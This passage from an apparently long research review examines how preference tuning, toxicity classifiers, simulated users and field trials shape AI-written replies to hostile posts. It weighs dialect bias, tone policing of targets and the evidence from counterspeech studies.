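Developers can also keep a separate reward model for each culture and choose which one to train with. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for PRISM raters from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The method starts from an existing "global" reward model and uses it to decide which of a country's preferences to learn from.

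They first filter the data, keeping a pair only if the global model gives the country's chosen reply less than some probability τ of winning. They then weight each remaining pair by

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\mathrm{glo}}(y_w) - r_{\mathrm{glo}}(y_l))/T},\; 1\right)$$

Here r_glo is the global model's score, y_w is the chosen reply, y_l is the rejected one, and T sets how sharply the weight falls. A choice gets full weight if the global model also scores y_w higher than y_l, and almost none if it scores y_w much lower.

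Suppose the global model gives A a 58% chance of beating B. With τ at 0.5, the filter discards the one comparison in ten in which an immigrant chose A, which makes the immigrants look unanimous and exaggerates how different they are as a group. With T at 1, an immigrant's choice of B then counts as 0.72 of a choice. It would count as only 0.14 if the global model gave A an 88% chance, so the weighting plays down the group's sharpest differences.

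The table shows how often the reward models predicted raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only the pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the global model.

| Training | All pairs | Pairs where raters and global model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
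| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The best version was only 1.3 points better than ordinary fine-tuning on all pairs. With Tülu 3, a larger and newer starting model, weighting alone matched ordinary fine-tuning (63.0% versus 62.9%), and the combined method did worse. These results are weak evidence for keeping separate models in this form.

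The last column matters more for the targets of hostile posts. When a country's raters disagreed with the global model, the best version still matched the global model about 71% of the time. Oh and colleagues consider this partly desirable, because a model that follows every divergent preference may be learning extreme or careless ones. Some of the most extreme cases were bad replies, including an answer about cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. But a model that doesn't detect a slur for Aboriginal people could treat an Australian who rejects a reply for repeating it as the same kind of outlier.

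Oh and colleagues acknowledge that countries are not uniform either. The people who disagree on the community page live in the same town, so a national reward model would still pool their judgments. Grouping raters by what they value may work better. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes one cluster of raters who tolerate offensive language and care more about intent than impact, and another who dislike confrontational language but accept sarcasm. Raters in the second cluster might object to reply B's charge of prejudice whatever country they live in. But such a profile would not show whether a rater belongs to the group under attack.

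### Personalising the model to each rater

The smallest possible group is one person. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave each original PRISM rater a short list of learned numbers, which the model reads before the message. If ℓ(u) is the DPO loss with rater u's numbers and ℓ(u₀) is the loss with those of a generic user, training minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell(u) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(u_0)$$

The second term preserves what raters have in common, which the model can use for people it has no ratings from. The 530 raters who returned compared this model with three others without knowing which was which. By chance, each of the four models would be the favourite 25% of the time.

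| Model | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|
| Personalised DPO | 31.8% |
| DPO on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| No further training | 22.0% |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on people's ratings, whether pooled or personalised. After full conversations, raters scored the personalised model only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. The prompted models did badly partly because their replies were shorter. They were also small, so prompting may work better with current models.

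This is the best evidence that pooling does not always produce a model nobody likes. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be able to infer from people's questions much of what they want. That would not help with A and B, since everyone on the community page reads the same post. The raters also chose their own subjects, and probably few were in the middle of a quarrel.

Participants found it more acceptable for a system to learn about them from their own judgments or stated wishes (rated 74 out of 100) than to infer their preferences from things like demographics or chat history (52). Asking the town's immigrants to rate replies would therefore probably be more welcome than guessing from someone's name that they are an immigrant.

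Personalisation could also reward hostile users, since Kyrychenko and colleagues found that raters who wrote more toxic messages scored toxic replies higher. The shared term in the *PRISM-X* loss would reduce this problem but not prevent it. Flattery is also a risk, because raters scored sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers accounted for length.

A developer can avoid much of this by training the model's replies to a poster on other people's ratings rather than the poster's own. On the community page, immigrants and other residents could rate the replies.

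## Audits and interviews: minority speakers and the targets of hostility

Suppose an immigrant on the community page answers the poster. Her reply, E, reads: "Eleven years I've paid rent here, and I'm sick of hearing this. It's racist, and you should be ashamed of yourself." She is angry, but unlike the writer of reply C, she doesn't call the poster stupid or wish them gone. If raters or software mark E down for its tone, a model trained on those judgments could learn to treat anger like hers as the problem.

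Researchers have audited toxicity classifiers by comparing the errors the classifiers make on different groups' writing. They have also asked people who respond to hate online what they want from an AI tool.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

The best-documented bias is against African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for abuse. One classifier marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. The other wrongly marked 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in all five Twitter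 datasets they tested.

Some of the errors involve reclaimed words, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use, and others involve ordinary idiom. In 2019, Google's Perspective software gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, though in African American English it just means "I saw him yesterday", which scored under 10%.

Part of the problem is that raters see a text without knowing who wrote it. Sap, Card and colleagues had crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Without information about dialect, workers said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. When the researchers told them the dialect, the share fell to 33.1%, and when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race, it fell to 30.1%. Some workers may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

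Raters' attitudes also affect their labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as racist (0.09). Black and white raters did not differ in how offensive they found the dialect posts, so recruiting raters by race alone may not remove this bias. But that comparison used only five posts, and 13% of the raters were Black.

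Errors like these could compound on the community page, because a rater who sees nothing hostile in the original post would probably also think reply E was unprovoked.

### The cost of detoxifying a model

Biased labels can also affect the models trained on them. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce less abuse. One method fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, and the others used a classifier or a second model to steer or filter its output.

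They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method roughly doubled it on inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English but more than quadrupled it on inoffensive tweets that mentioned groups such as gay people or Muslims. Another method widened the gap between dialects as the researchers applied it more strongly. Perplexity on African American English was at first about three times as high as on white-aligned English, but almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models went off topic more often when the prompt was in African American English.

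Xu and colleagues blame the labels rather than any one method, because the datasets too often label dialect and mentions of minority identities as toxic. If they are right, preference tuning on the same labels should do similar harm. However, they did not test DPO, and some of the harm they found came from training on website comments and testing on tweets.

### What newer audits find

The dialect bias persists. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) audited toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English. Its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high.

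*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined preference tuning more directly, by auditing 17 reward models, some of them trained with DPO. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. On the translated text, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model favoured a refusal when a request for a partner's phone PIN was in mainstream English, but favoured the answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

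All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than its translation into African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. This may partly reflect awkward translation, since speakers of the dialect had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural. On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher and nine scored African American English higher, including the three with "DPO" in their names. This test is also flawed, because the texts were mostly tweets and had no prompt. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on African American English is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are biased against it.

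Whether a preference for mainstream English does harm depends on the model's role. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect, so they may not want a chatbot to imitate them. But a tool with the same preference that rewrites a user's draft would remove the user's dialect from a comment posted under their name.

The most recent audit, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), tested whether software can tell hate from harmless text that looks like it, such as friendly swearing, reclaimed slurs, or replies that quote hate to condemn it. The hateful examples contained no slurs, swearing or open insults, much like the post on the community page. The audit did not test African American English separately. The table gives the error rates in English for an older kind of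 toxicity classifier and for three "guard models", which are language models trained to screen text for safety.

| System | Harmless text flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% |

The toxicity classifier flagged 58% of the implicit hate and 52% of the harmless text, so it barely distinguished the two. If an immigrant quoted "go home" to condemn it, such software might well flag her comment and pass the post she quoted. The smallest guard model flagged about 65% of counterspeech and 52% of reclaimed slurs.

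The larger Qwen model did much better in English and most other languages, but it missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic text, its highest rate among the 11 languages tested.

Two of the researchers run a company that makes competing moderation software and the third advises it, so they have an interest in these results. They also used the guard models outside their intended task of screening requests to chatbots. None of these newer audits covers the leading models of late 2026, which a developer might well use as judges.

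### How anger becomes the rejected reply

A developer could build preference data by running pairs of inoffensive replies, one in African American English and one in white-aligned English, through the first of the 2019 classifiers, keeping only the pairs in which it flags exactly one reply, and marking that reply as rejected. If the classifier's errors on the two replies are independent, it would flag only the African American English reply in 42% of pairs (0.46 × 0.91) and only the other in 5% (0.09 × 0.54). The rejected reply would therefore be the one in African American English in about 90% of the pairs kept, and training on them with DPO would make the model less likely to write in that dialect.

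Anger can come to predict rejection in the same way. Wehner and Fritz made their pairs by choosing the least toxic of several replies and rejecting the most toxic. If the candidates on the community page were A, B and E, a toxicity classifier would probably give E the highest score, so E would be rejected and A or B chosen.

Rejecting reply E is worse than rejecting reply C, because E contains no abuse for the model to avoid. E differs from A in its anger, its accusation of racism and its account of the writer's own life, and training would make all of these less likely.

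Labels based on what happens next can have the same effect. In the incivility formula that Hong and colleagues used, one angry comment from the immigrant would add 0.8 to the thread's score if the software counted it as uncivil, while her silence would add nothing. A reply that drove her off the page would therefore look better than one that encouraged her to speak.

A developer could counter this with pairs of equally angry replies, so that anger no longer predicts the label. Reply E would be the chosen one, and the rejected one would attack the poster's intelligence or family. The developer could also tell raters who wrote each reply before they judge it, as in the 2019 experiment.

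The audits make this problem plausible, but they tested classifiers and reward models rather than models tuned to answer hostility. How much of the bias reaches a tuned model depends on its preference pairs and how long training lasts. A direct test would be to give the tuned model the same angry draft in two dialects and compare the rewrites.

### What counterspeakers want from a tool

*Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (Mun, Buerger and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of what counterspeakers want. In 2023, the researchers interviewed ten experienced counterspeakers from six countries, including Ethiopia, Cameroon and the United States, and surveyed 342 ordinary social media users. Of those surveyed, 45% said they replied to hate as allies about as often as they did as members of the group under attack.

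People mostly wanted help with facts. Of the survey participants, 66% liked the idea of a bot that posts relevant facts, and 58% thought a tool that suggests facts to the writer would be useful. The experienced counterspeakers also wanted help finding hateful posts, but preferred to control the reply themselves. Ordinary users were more open to letting AI do the whole job.

Many feared losing their own voice. One survey participant said of a reply to hate, "I want it to come from me", because it expressed what they stood for. Another wanted a tool that could write exactly as they would. For some experienced counterspeakers, writing the reply was part of the benefit because it made them feel less helpless. An interviewee from Cameroon doubted that a model trained on Western data would recognise hate speech there.

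Others wanted help staying calm. One survey participant thought an AI's "emotional detachment could help me remain composed". Fear of angry or threatening responses had kept 31% from replying to hate at some point. But 36% had tried to shame a poster, which a tool tuned for de-escalation would probably discourage.

Ding, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing*, tried to preserve the writer's voice by having the model suggest revisions only after the user has written a draft. Before drafting, users of their tool, CounterQuill, learn about hate speech, then mark the harmful parts of a post and plan a response. The 20 people who tested it reported feeling confident and in control. However, CounterQuill teaches empathy as an effective strategy and can make a draft sound more empathetic, so a user who wants to post something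 like reply E may still feel pressure to soften it. Participants in Schmidt and Koch's study wanted to be able to express anger directly.

These studies are good at identifying concerns that a developer might miss, but they can't show how common those concerns are among targets of hate. An organisation that works on responses to hate speech invited Mun and colleagues' ten interviewees, and 83% of the survey participants were white. The participants were also mostly imagining future tools. They did not compare a model's replies before and after preference tuning, so their answers can't show whether tuning would make them feel less like the author.

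### A division of labour between people and AI

Researchers and practitioners met in Munich in early 2025 to discuss AI in counterspeech. Their report for the Bavarian research institute bidt, *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI could help people find hate, decide whether to respond, write a reply and cope with the aftermath. It also warns of biased training data, false statements and a loss of trust in online conversation. When developers keep only the labels that most raters agree on, a classifier can miss forms of hate that the targeted minorities understand best.

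The group's main proposal is that AI should help write logical or de-escalating replies and patiently point out contradictions, while people express empathy and stand up for targets. On the community page, a model might supply the housing figure in reply B, and a neighbour might tell the immigrants that they belong there.

The proposal rests partly on research in which people rated AI-written text as less empathetic than human text. Kim and colleagues' raters, by contrast, rated their model's replies as far more empathetic than the original Reddit comments. It may matter whether readers know that a machine wrote the text. Obermaier and colleagues also cite a study in which only a quarter of Germans who had seen online hate stepped in. If the neighbours leave the thread to the AI, it will answer the poster patiently, but the immigrants may get no support from anyone.

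### The objection to asking for calm

Tone policing means dismissing a complaint because of the anger in it. The objection to tuning for de-escalation is that asking everyone to be calm is harder on the person under attack than on the attacker. The poster can tell immigrants to leave without using a rude word, and can easily stay calm because the poster's own home is not at stake. The woman who wrote reply E has to control her temper while a neighbour argues that she should go, and again each time someone posts the same thing. If she loses her temper, the conversation turns to her manners, but if she keeps it, the thread looks like a polite disagreement about housing and her neighbours can't see how much the post hurt.

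The audits strengthen this objection. Software that misses hate without rude words but flags harmless counterspeech holds the target to a stricter standard than the attacker. If she also writes in a dialect that the software rates as toxic, she has to change how she writes as well as how she feels. A model could apply this bias on thousands of pages, rather than the one page a biased moderator affects.

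Some counterspeakers already hold back. One interviewee told Mun and colleagues, "The less I say, the less room I give people to attack." The researchers recommend designing tools for empathetic conversation, but warn that too much of this could leave people less room to express negative emotions.

A defender of tuning can reply that a firm comment can also be civil. Reply B calls the post prejudice and corrects its claim without insulting anyone. A developer can train a model to write like that without asking targets to do the same, and a bot that answers the poster calmly may spare targets from having to answer. The objection is stronger when a model rewrites a target's draft, particularly since such rewrites have sometimes changed the writer's opinion. It also applies when a model decides whose comments other people see.

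Targets and bystanders may also gain from lower hostility. Obermaier and colleagues describe evidence that hate speech causes victims stress and drives bystanders out of discussions because they fear becoming targets. Mun and colleagues add that public shaming can escalate a conflict, and that some people who post hateful things don't intend harm and may be willing to change. An immigrant might therefore welcome a reply that stopped the poster from posting something worse.

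This defends reply B better than reply A. The research Obermaier and colleagues cite on helping targets is about messages of support, and A offers the immigrants only a hearing. They note that a target may see some counterspeech as shallow sympathy for the attacker, and A might look that way to the woman who wrote E. A developer can answer much of the objection by telling raters to reject contempt and threats but not anger, and by including targets among the raters. A rewriting tool should also let her post E as she wrote it.

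## Simulated conversations: when models play the hostile users

A developer can have a second language model play the hostile user and watch how the conversation goes. No real person gets insulted, and the developer can repeat the same quarrel hundreds of times. Simulated conversations can supply training pairs, as they did for the motivational interviewing counsellor, and can also test a finished model.

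### A prompt as the baseline to beat

Sun and colleagues tested their Nonviolent Communication rules on simulated users. They put the rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation. Three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters were tested with both the rules and a standard prompt. The users complained about everyday conflicts, such as an employee's missed deadline. Each condition had 500 conversations of five turns, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the change in the user's state on a scale from −2 to +2.

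Three models of different sizes played the users, because Sun and colleagues had noticed that larger models expressed grievances more persistently. The table shows how often conversations with the most resistant user escalated, according to DeepSeek-V3 and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Assistant | DeepSeek, standard prompt | DeepSeek, with rules | Claude, standard prompt | Claude, with rules |
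|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0% | 62.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% | 76.4% | 85.6% | 74.0% |

Less escalation did not always mean that more users calmed down. With the Llama assistant, the share of users who calmed down rose only from 24.4% to 26.6% by DeepSeek's scores, and that increase could be due to chance. Most of the other users who no longer escalated just repeated their complaint. The average score stayed below zero for all three assistants.

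A tuned model should at least beat this simple baseline, but an even simpler one might do nearly as well. The prompt opens by telling the assistant that its goal is to reduce escalation. Sun and colleagues didn't test that sentence alone, so their experiment can't separate the effect of Nonviolent Communication from the effect of asking for calm.

The choice of simulated user mattered far more than the rules. With the standard prompt, Mistral had the lowest escalation rate of the three assistants with the medium-resistance user (18.4%) and the highest with the most resistant one. A developer comparing assistants could therefore have picked or rejected Mistral depending on which model played the user. Llama-3.1-8B played the most resistant user, and the Llama assistant, which was the same model, had the lowest escalation rate with that user.

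The description of the paper's main example seems not to match the printed transcripts. Sun and colleagues write that a manager threatened "consequences" after the standard assistant listed practical steps, but in the transcript that manager worries about seeming to attack the employee. The manager who talked to the assistant with the rules ends by asking how to make the employee "understand the consequences", yet they count that conversation as significant de-escalation. The description and the transcripts may come from different runs.

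### What the prompt forbids

The rules contain value judgments. They forbid the assistant from encouraging "calling out" others or framing people as right or wrong, and they end with the statement that its role is "not to judge who is right". This closely follows the theory of Nonviolent Communication. *Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) lists the kinds of speech that the theory treats as harmful, including moral judgments and the idea that someone deserves punishment.

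These rules do little harm when a manager is angry about a deadline. But suppose the woman who wrote reply E asks the assistant how to answer her neighbour. It could help her describe what happened, how she felt and what she needs, but it probably couldn't help her call the post racist, or even use reply B's word "prejudice", without breaking its rules. The prompt mentions differences in power only as one of the things to consider before suggesting a confrontation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that ways of mediating conflict vary across cultures.

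One advantage of a prompt over tuning is that anyone can read the values written in it and delete a line. If a model had learned from thousands of preference pairs never to call anyone out, a developer would find that rule much harder to notice or remove.

### Scoring mediators of flame wars

To test models as mediators, Li and colleagues collected 1,834 Reddit posts, had Gemini 2.5 rate how likely each was to contain a flame war, and kept 737. Twelve models then judged each thread and wrote a message to steer it.

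To define good mediation, Li and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 each propose five to ten principles for every thread. GPT-4.1 merged the lists, and three trained annotators kept, edited, deleted or added principles. An LLM judge then scored each mediation from 1 to 10. The human check makes the principles more trustworthy, but the annotators started from the models' proposals. If all three models had proposed that a mediator stay neutral, an annotator would have had to think of the alternative unprompted.

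The twelve averages ranged only from 7.81 to 8.41. Commercial models tended to score higher than open ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that the difference is clear. But GPT-5, a commercial model that had helped to draft the principles, tied at 8.21 with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The judge, Llama-3-8B, was also a small model and may not have been able to tell adequate mediation from good mediation.

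Li and colleagues also inserted mediations into the threads and had a model write the users' next replies. Across the six open models in their table, the rate of negative words in these replies ranged from 25.4 after Qwen3-4B's mediations to 39.9 after Qwen2.5-7B's. They describe these results as reductions in toxicity, but the table has no row for threads without a mediator, so readers can't tell how large the effect was, and the weakest mediator may even have made the replies more negative. They also name two different models as the one that played the users, and one of these is Qwen3-4B, the mediator with the best result.

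The models' mediations were longer and denser than the human texts Li and colleagues compared them with, and harder to read by about two standard deviations. They also contained fewer questions, fewer uses of "you" and fewer toxic words. However, it's unclear what the human texts were. Li and colleagues describe them as mediations by trained annotators and cite *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) as the source, but Ye and colleagues describe their data as 1.8 million ordinary Reddit comments, labelled by whether moderators removed them. If the human sample came from those comments, the comparison mostly shows that models write more formally than Reddit users.

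### A simulation with an unmediated comparison

In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) used six open models to generate 720 discussions that began with comments from real arguments. Some of the simulated participants were trolls. Some discussions had no facilitator, while in others the model also played a facilitator who could comment after every post.

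Without a facilitator, the participants' average toxicity was 0.184 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. A facilitator with only a basic instruction, such as to keep the discussion civil, lowered it by 0.030. Facilitators given one of two sets of guidelines written for humans lowered it by 0.032 and 0.040. Most of the benefit came from having a facilitator, which is a reason to test Sun and colleagues' rules against a one-line request for calm. Neither set of guidelines was significantly better than the basic instruction at changing a user's first reply after the facilitator stepped in.

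The facilitators also commented at nearly every opportunity, even though they were instructed to step in only when necessary. Tsirmpas and colleagues expect this fault to carry over to discussions between people. That seems likely, since it concerns the facilitator's behaviour more than the users'. They also estimate that a discussion costs $9.31 with human participants but between half a cent and 25 cents with models.

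The participants were less convincing. They ignored the trolls unless the researchers told them to react to provocation, and they replied 97% of the time even when they could stay silent. People leave real threads, so a simulation in which everyone keeps talking can't show whether a reply drives the immigrants off the community page.

### When people play the disputants

Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, used people as the disputants. In their scenario, a buyer ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey but received a generic one. The seller denies promising a Kobe Bryant jersey, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Many disputes ended without an agreement, even though participants could earn a bonus by reaching one.

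In the first part of the study, GPT-4 read recorded disputes one exchange at a time and rated how badly each needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 for disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.2 for those the participants resolved. The ratings were also higher when participants reported more frustration. The averages include the last exchanges, when a breakdown may already have been obvious.

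Novice human mediators read some of the same disputes and decided when to step in and what to write. The researchers then took 20 disputes in which both a novice and GPT-4 had intervened. They showed each of 106 observers one dispute with both interventions, without saying which was which. 71 observers preferred GPT-4's intervention and 35 preferred the novice's. Observers also rated GPT-4's higher for timing, reasons and chance of helping. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wrote more convincing interventions than untrained people did, but the disputants never saw the interventions.

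In the second part, 98 pairs argued in a live chat that included a novice human mediator. Of the disputes where the mediator stepped in, 81% ended in agreement, and of those where the mediator stayed silent, 77% did, a difference that could easily be chance. The mediators rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did. So an intervention that looks good to an outsider may do little for the people in the dispute.

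Hale and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark where it would have intervened in these conversations. For the half of the mediators whose timing was closest to the model's, 11% of disputes ended in deadlock, compared with 29% for the other half. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is promising. But in an easy dispute, the mediator and the model may both see no reason to step in. Their timing would then match perfectly, and the dispute would probably end well anyway.

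A second comparison avoids part of this problem by leaving out mediators who never intervened. Deadlock was less likely when the human mediator's messages had the same purpose as the model's, such as clearing up a misunderstanding. This is still only a correlation, and Hale and colleagues acknowledge that no model mediated a live dispute.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users may not react to a challenge as people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with a simulated one. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

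This simulator reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When another model judged the assistant's position correct, the simulator pushed back after 21% of challenges and 16% of endorsements, while people pushed back after 19% and 7%. Reply B challenges the poster with a correct figure, so a simulation with such a user would understate how much more resistance B provokes than a reply that agrees with the poster. Two Claude simulators responded to challenges more like people did, but they pushed back far too often overall. Huang concludes that researchers should check each simulator separately. The conversations came from general chatbot use, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a quarrel.

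Simulated users can also be too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same problems to a customer-service assistant. The assistant solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. In a small test, instructions meant to make a simulator more realistic made some features of its behaviour more human but made the overall match worse.

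Simulated disputants aren't always too mild, however. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), models playing both sides of the same jersey dispute expressed more anger than people on average, but their anger varied less from one dispute to the next. A mediator tested on them would rarely encounter very calm or furious disputants.

Models also struggle to play quietly malicious characters. In *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), their role-playing scores fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for villains, and they often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. The poster on the community page is hostile without using a rude word. A model playing that poster might start shouting, and a reply that calms a shouting character may have no effect on a composed one.

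The errors are larger for some groups than for others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared how often an assistant succeeded with simulated shoppers and with real ones. The simulation was off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. A developer who relied on it would get less accurate results for speakers of African American English, whose writing is already misjudged by toxicity software.

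### When the user and the judge share the assistant's values

Simulation is most useful for controlled comparisons. A developer can give two versions of a model the same opening post and the same opponent, repeat the test hundreds of times, and discard versions that insult people or reply even when they should stay silent. The developer can also try replies that would be unethical to test on someone in distress.

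But the three models in such a test may have similar standards for what is constructive. Suppose they all favor balance over argument, as GPT-4 does. The assistant writes reply A, the simulated poster softens because its model predicts that people respond that way to acknowledgement, and the judge records de-escalation. On Sun and colleagues' scale, a user who acknowledges another perspective scores +1. The test would give the same result whether reply A calms real posters or only simulated ones.

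Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different errors from the first. DeepSeek and Claude both found less escalation with the rules, but they may share errors, since the counterspeech judges agreed with one another far more than with experts. Models' predictions may be too optimistic about feelings in particular. Shen and colleagues had three models predict how remarks in simulated arguments between friends, partners and relatives would make the listener feel. The models mostly predicted a better reaction than human raters did, and they made poor use of the relationship's history. On the community page, a judge like that could miss how eleven years of similar posts have affected the woman who wrote reply E.

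Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For hostile posts, those people would need to include some who had been targets of such posts, because the simulated conversations with Sun and colleagues' assistant included only the angry user.

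## Field experiments: what hostile users and bystanders do next

Someone who posts a hostile comment can delete it, ignore a reply or carry on elsewhere, and bystanders can like the comment without commenting themselves. In field experiments, researchers randomly choose which hostile posts get a reply, so that they can distinguish the reply's effect on these reactions from a quarrel dying down on its own.

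### Empathy and warnings on Twitter/X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 people who had posted hate on Twitter/X in June and July 2024. They registered their plan in advance and checked by hand that the posts were hateful. Some users got no reply, and the others got one of four kinds of reply, each combining one of two strategies with one of two ways of writing.

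One strategy was to ask for empathy with the people under attack, whereas reply A sympathized with both sides. The other was to warn the poster of the consequences they could face, as in "This is hate speech! Such posts can damage your personal and professional reputation". The generic replies were stock messages, five for each strategy. Llama 3 70B wrote the tailored replies, each for a particular post.

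The table gives the averages for each group. Software identified the hateful posts, and Perspective scored toxicity in the two weeks before and after the reply.

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
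| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |

The generic warning worked best. After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, Bär and colleagues estimate that it prevented about one hateful post per user (1.03, p = 0.022), a reduction of roughly 11%. No other reply clearly reduced the number of hateful posts, and none clearly changed toxicity compared with no reply.

The evidence that model-written replies backfire comes mostly from comparing them with generic ones. Users who got a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got a generic warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.8 percentage points more after tailored empathetic replies than after generic ones (p = 0.048). The raw gap in the table is 6.8 points, but the adjustment removed more than half of it.

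Tailored appeals to empathy did worse than no reply on one measure, making users 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the post (p = 0.035). Generic appeals to empathy lowered deletions by almost as much (2.6 points, p = 0.055), so the appeal to empathy is a more likely cause than the model.

All these effects could be due to chance. Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no reply had any effect. Four passed, with p-values between 0.022 and 0.048, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. The trial is therefore better evidence that tailored replies did little good than that they did harm.

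Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognised that a model had written the tailored replies and felt deceived, or resented empathy from a machine. They cite research in which people were more likely to identify tailored messages as machine-written, but they did not ask the users who they thought had replied.

Tone may also explain the result. Llama was instructed to avoid confrontational language and keep a "respectful and constructive" tone, even in warnings, whereas the stock example opens with an accusation. The tailored warnings may therefore have been softer than the generic ones, which could be partly why they did worse.

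### Fewer likes and more replies in Poland

An earlier trial, reported in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023), had a more encouraging result. GPT-4 answered Polish posts that attacked Ukrainian refugees. For each post, software picked the three most relevant of 23 trusted articles, and GPT-4 wrote a short reply that could cite them. People checked every reply before it was posted from an account openly labelled as a bot. Over four weeks the account posted 753 replies, and 729 similar posts got none.

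The researchers measured engagement as the likes a post gained divided by the views it gained. Among original posts that gained at least ten views, those with a reply got 2.7 likes per 100 views, 23% fewer than the 3.5 for those without.

This was the only clear result among four overlapping sets of posts. For original posts with at least 100 views, engagement fell by 8%, which could easily be chance, so most of the effect must come from posts that few people saw. For comments in other people's threads, engagement rose by 8% in one set and fell by 16% in the other, and neither change was clear.

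The two groups may also have differed slightly. Reviewers rejected 168 of GPT-4's drafts for reasons such as poor quality or invented facts, and the posts those drafts answered were dropped from the trial. The comparison group, whose posts received no replies, had no such screening. If reviewers rejected drafts more often for certain kinds of post, those posts would be more common in the comparison group.

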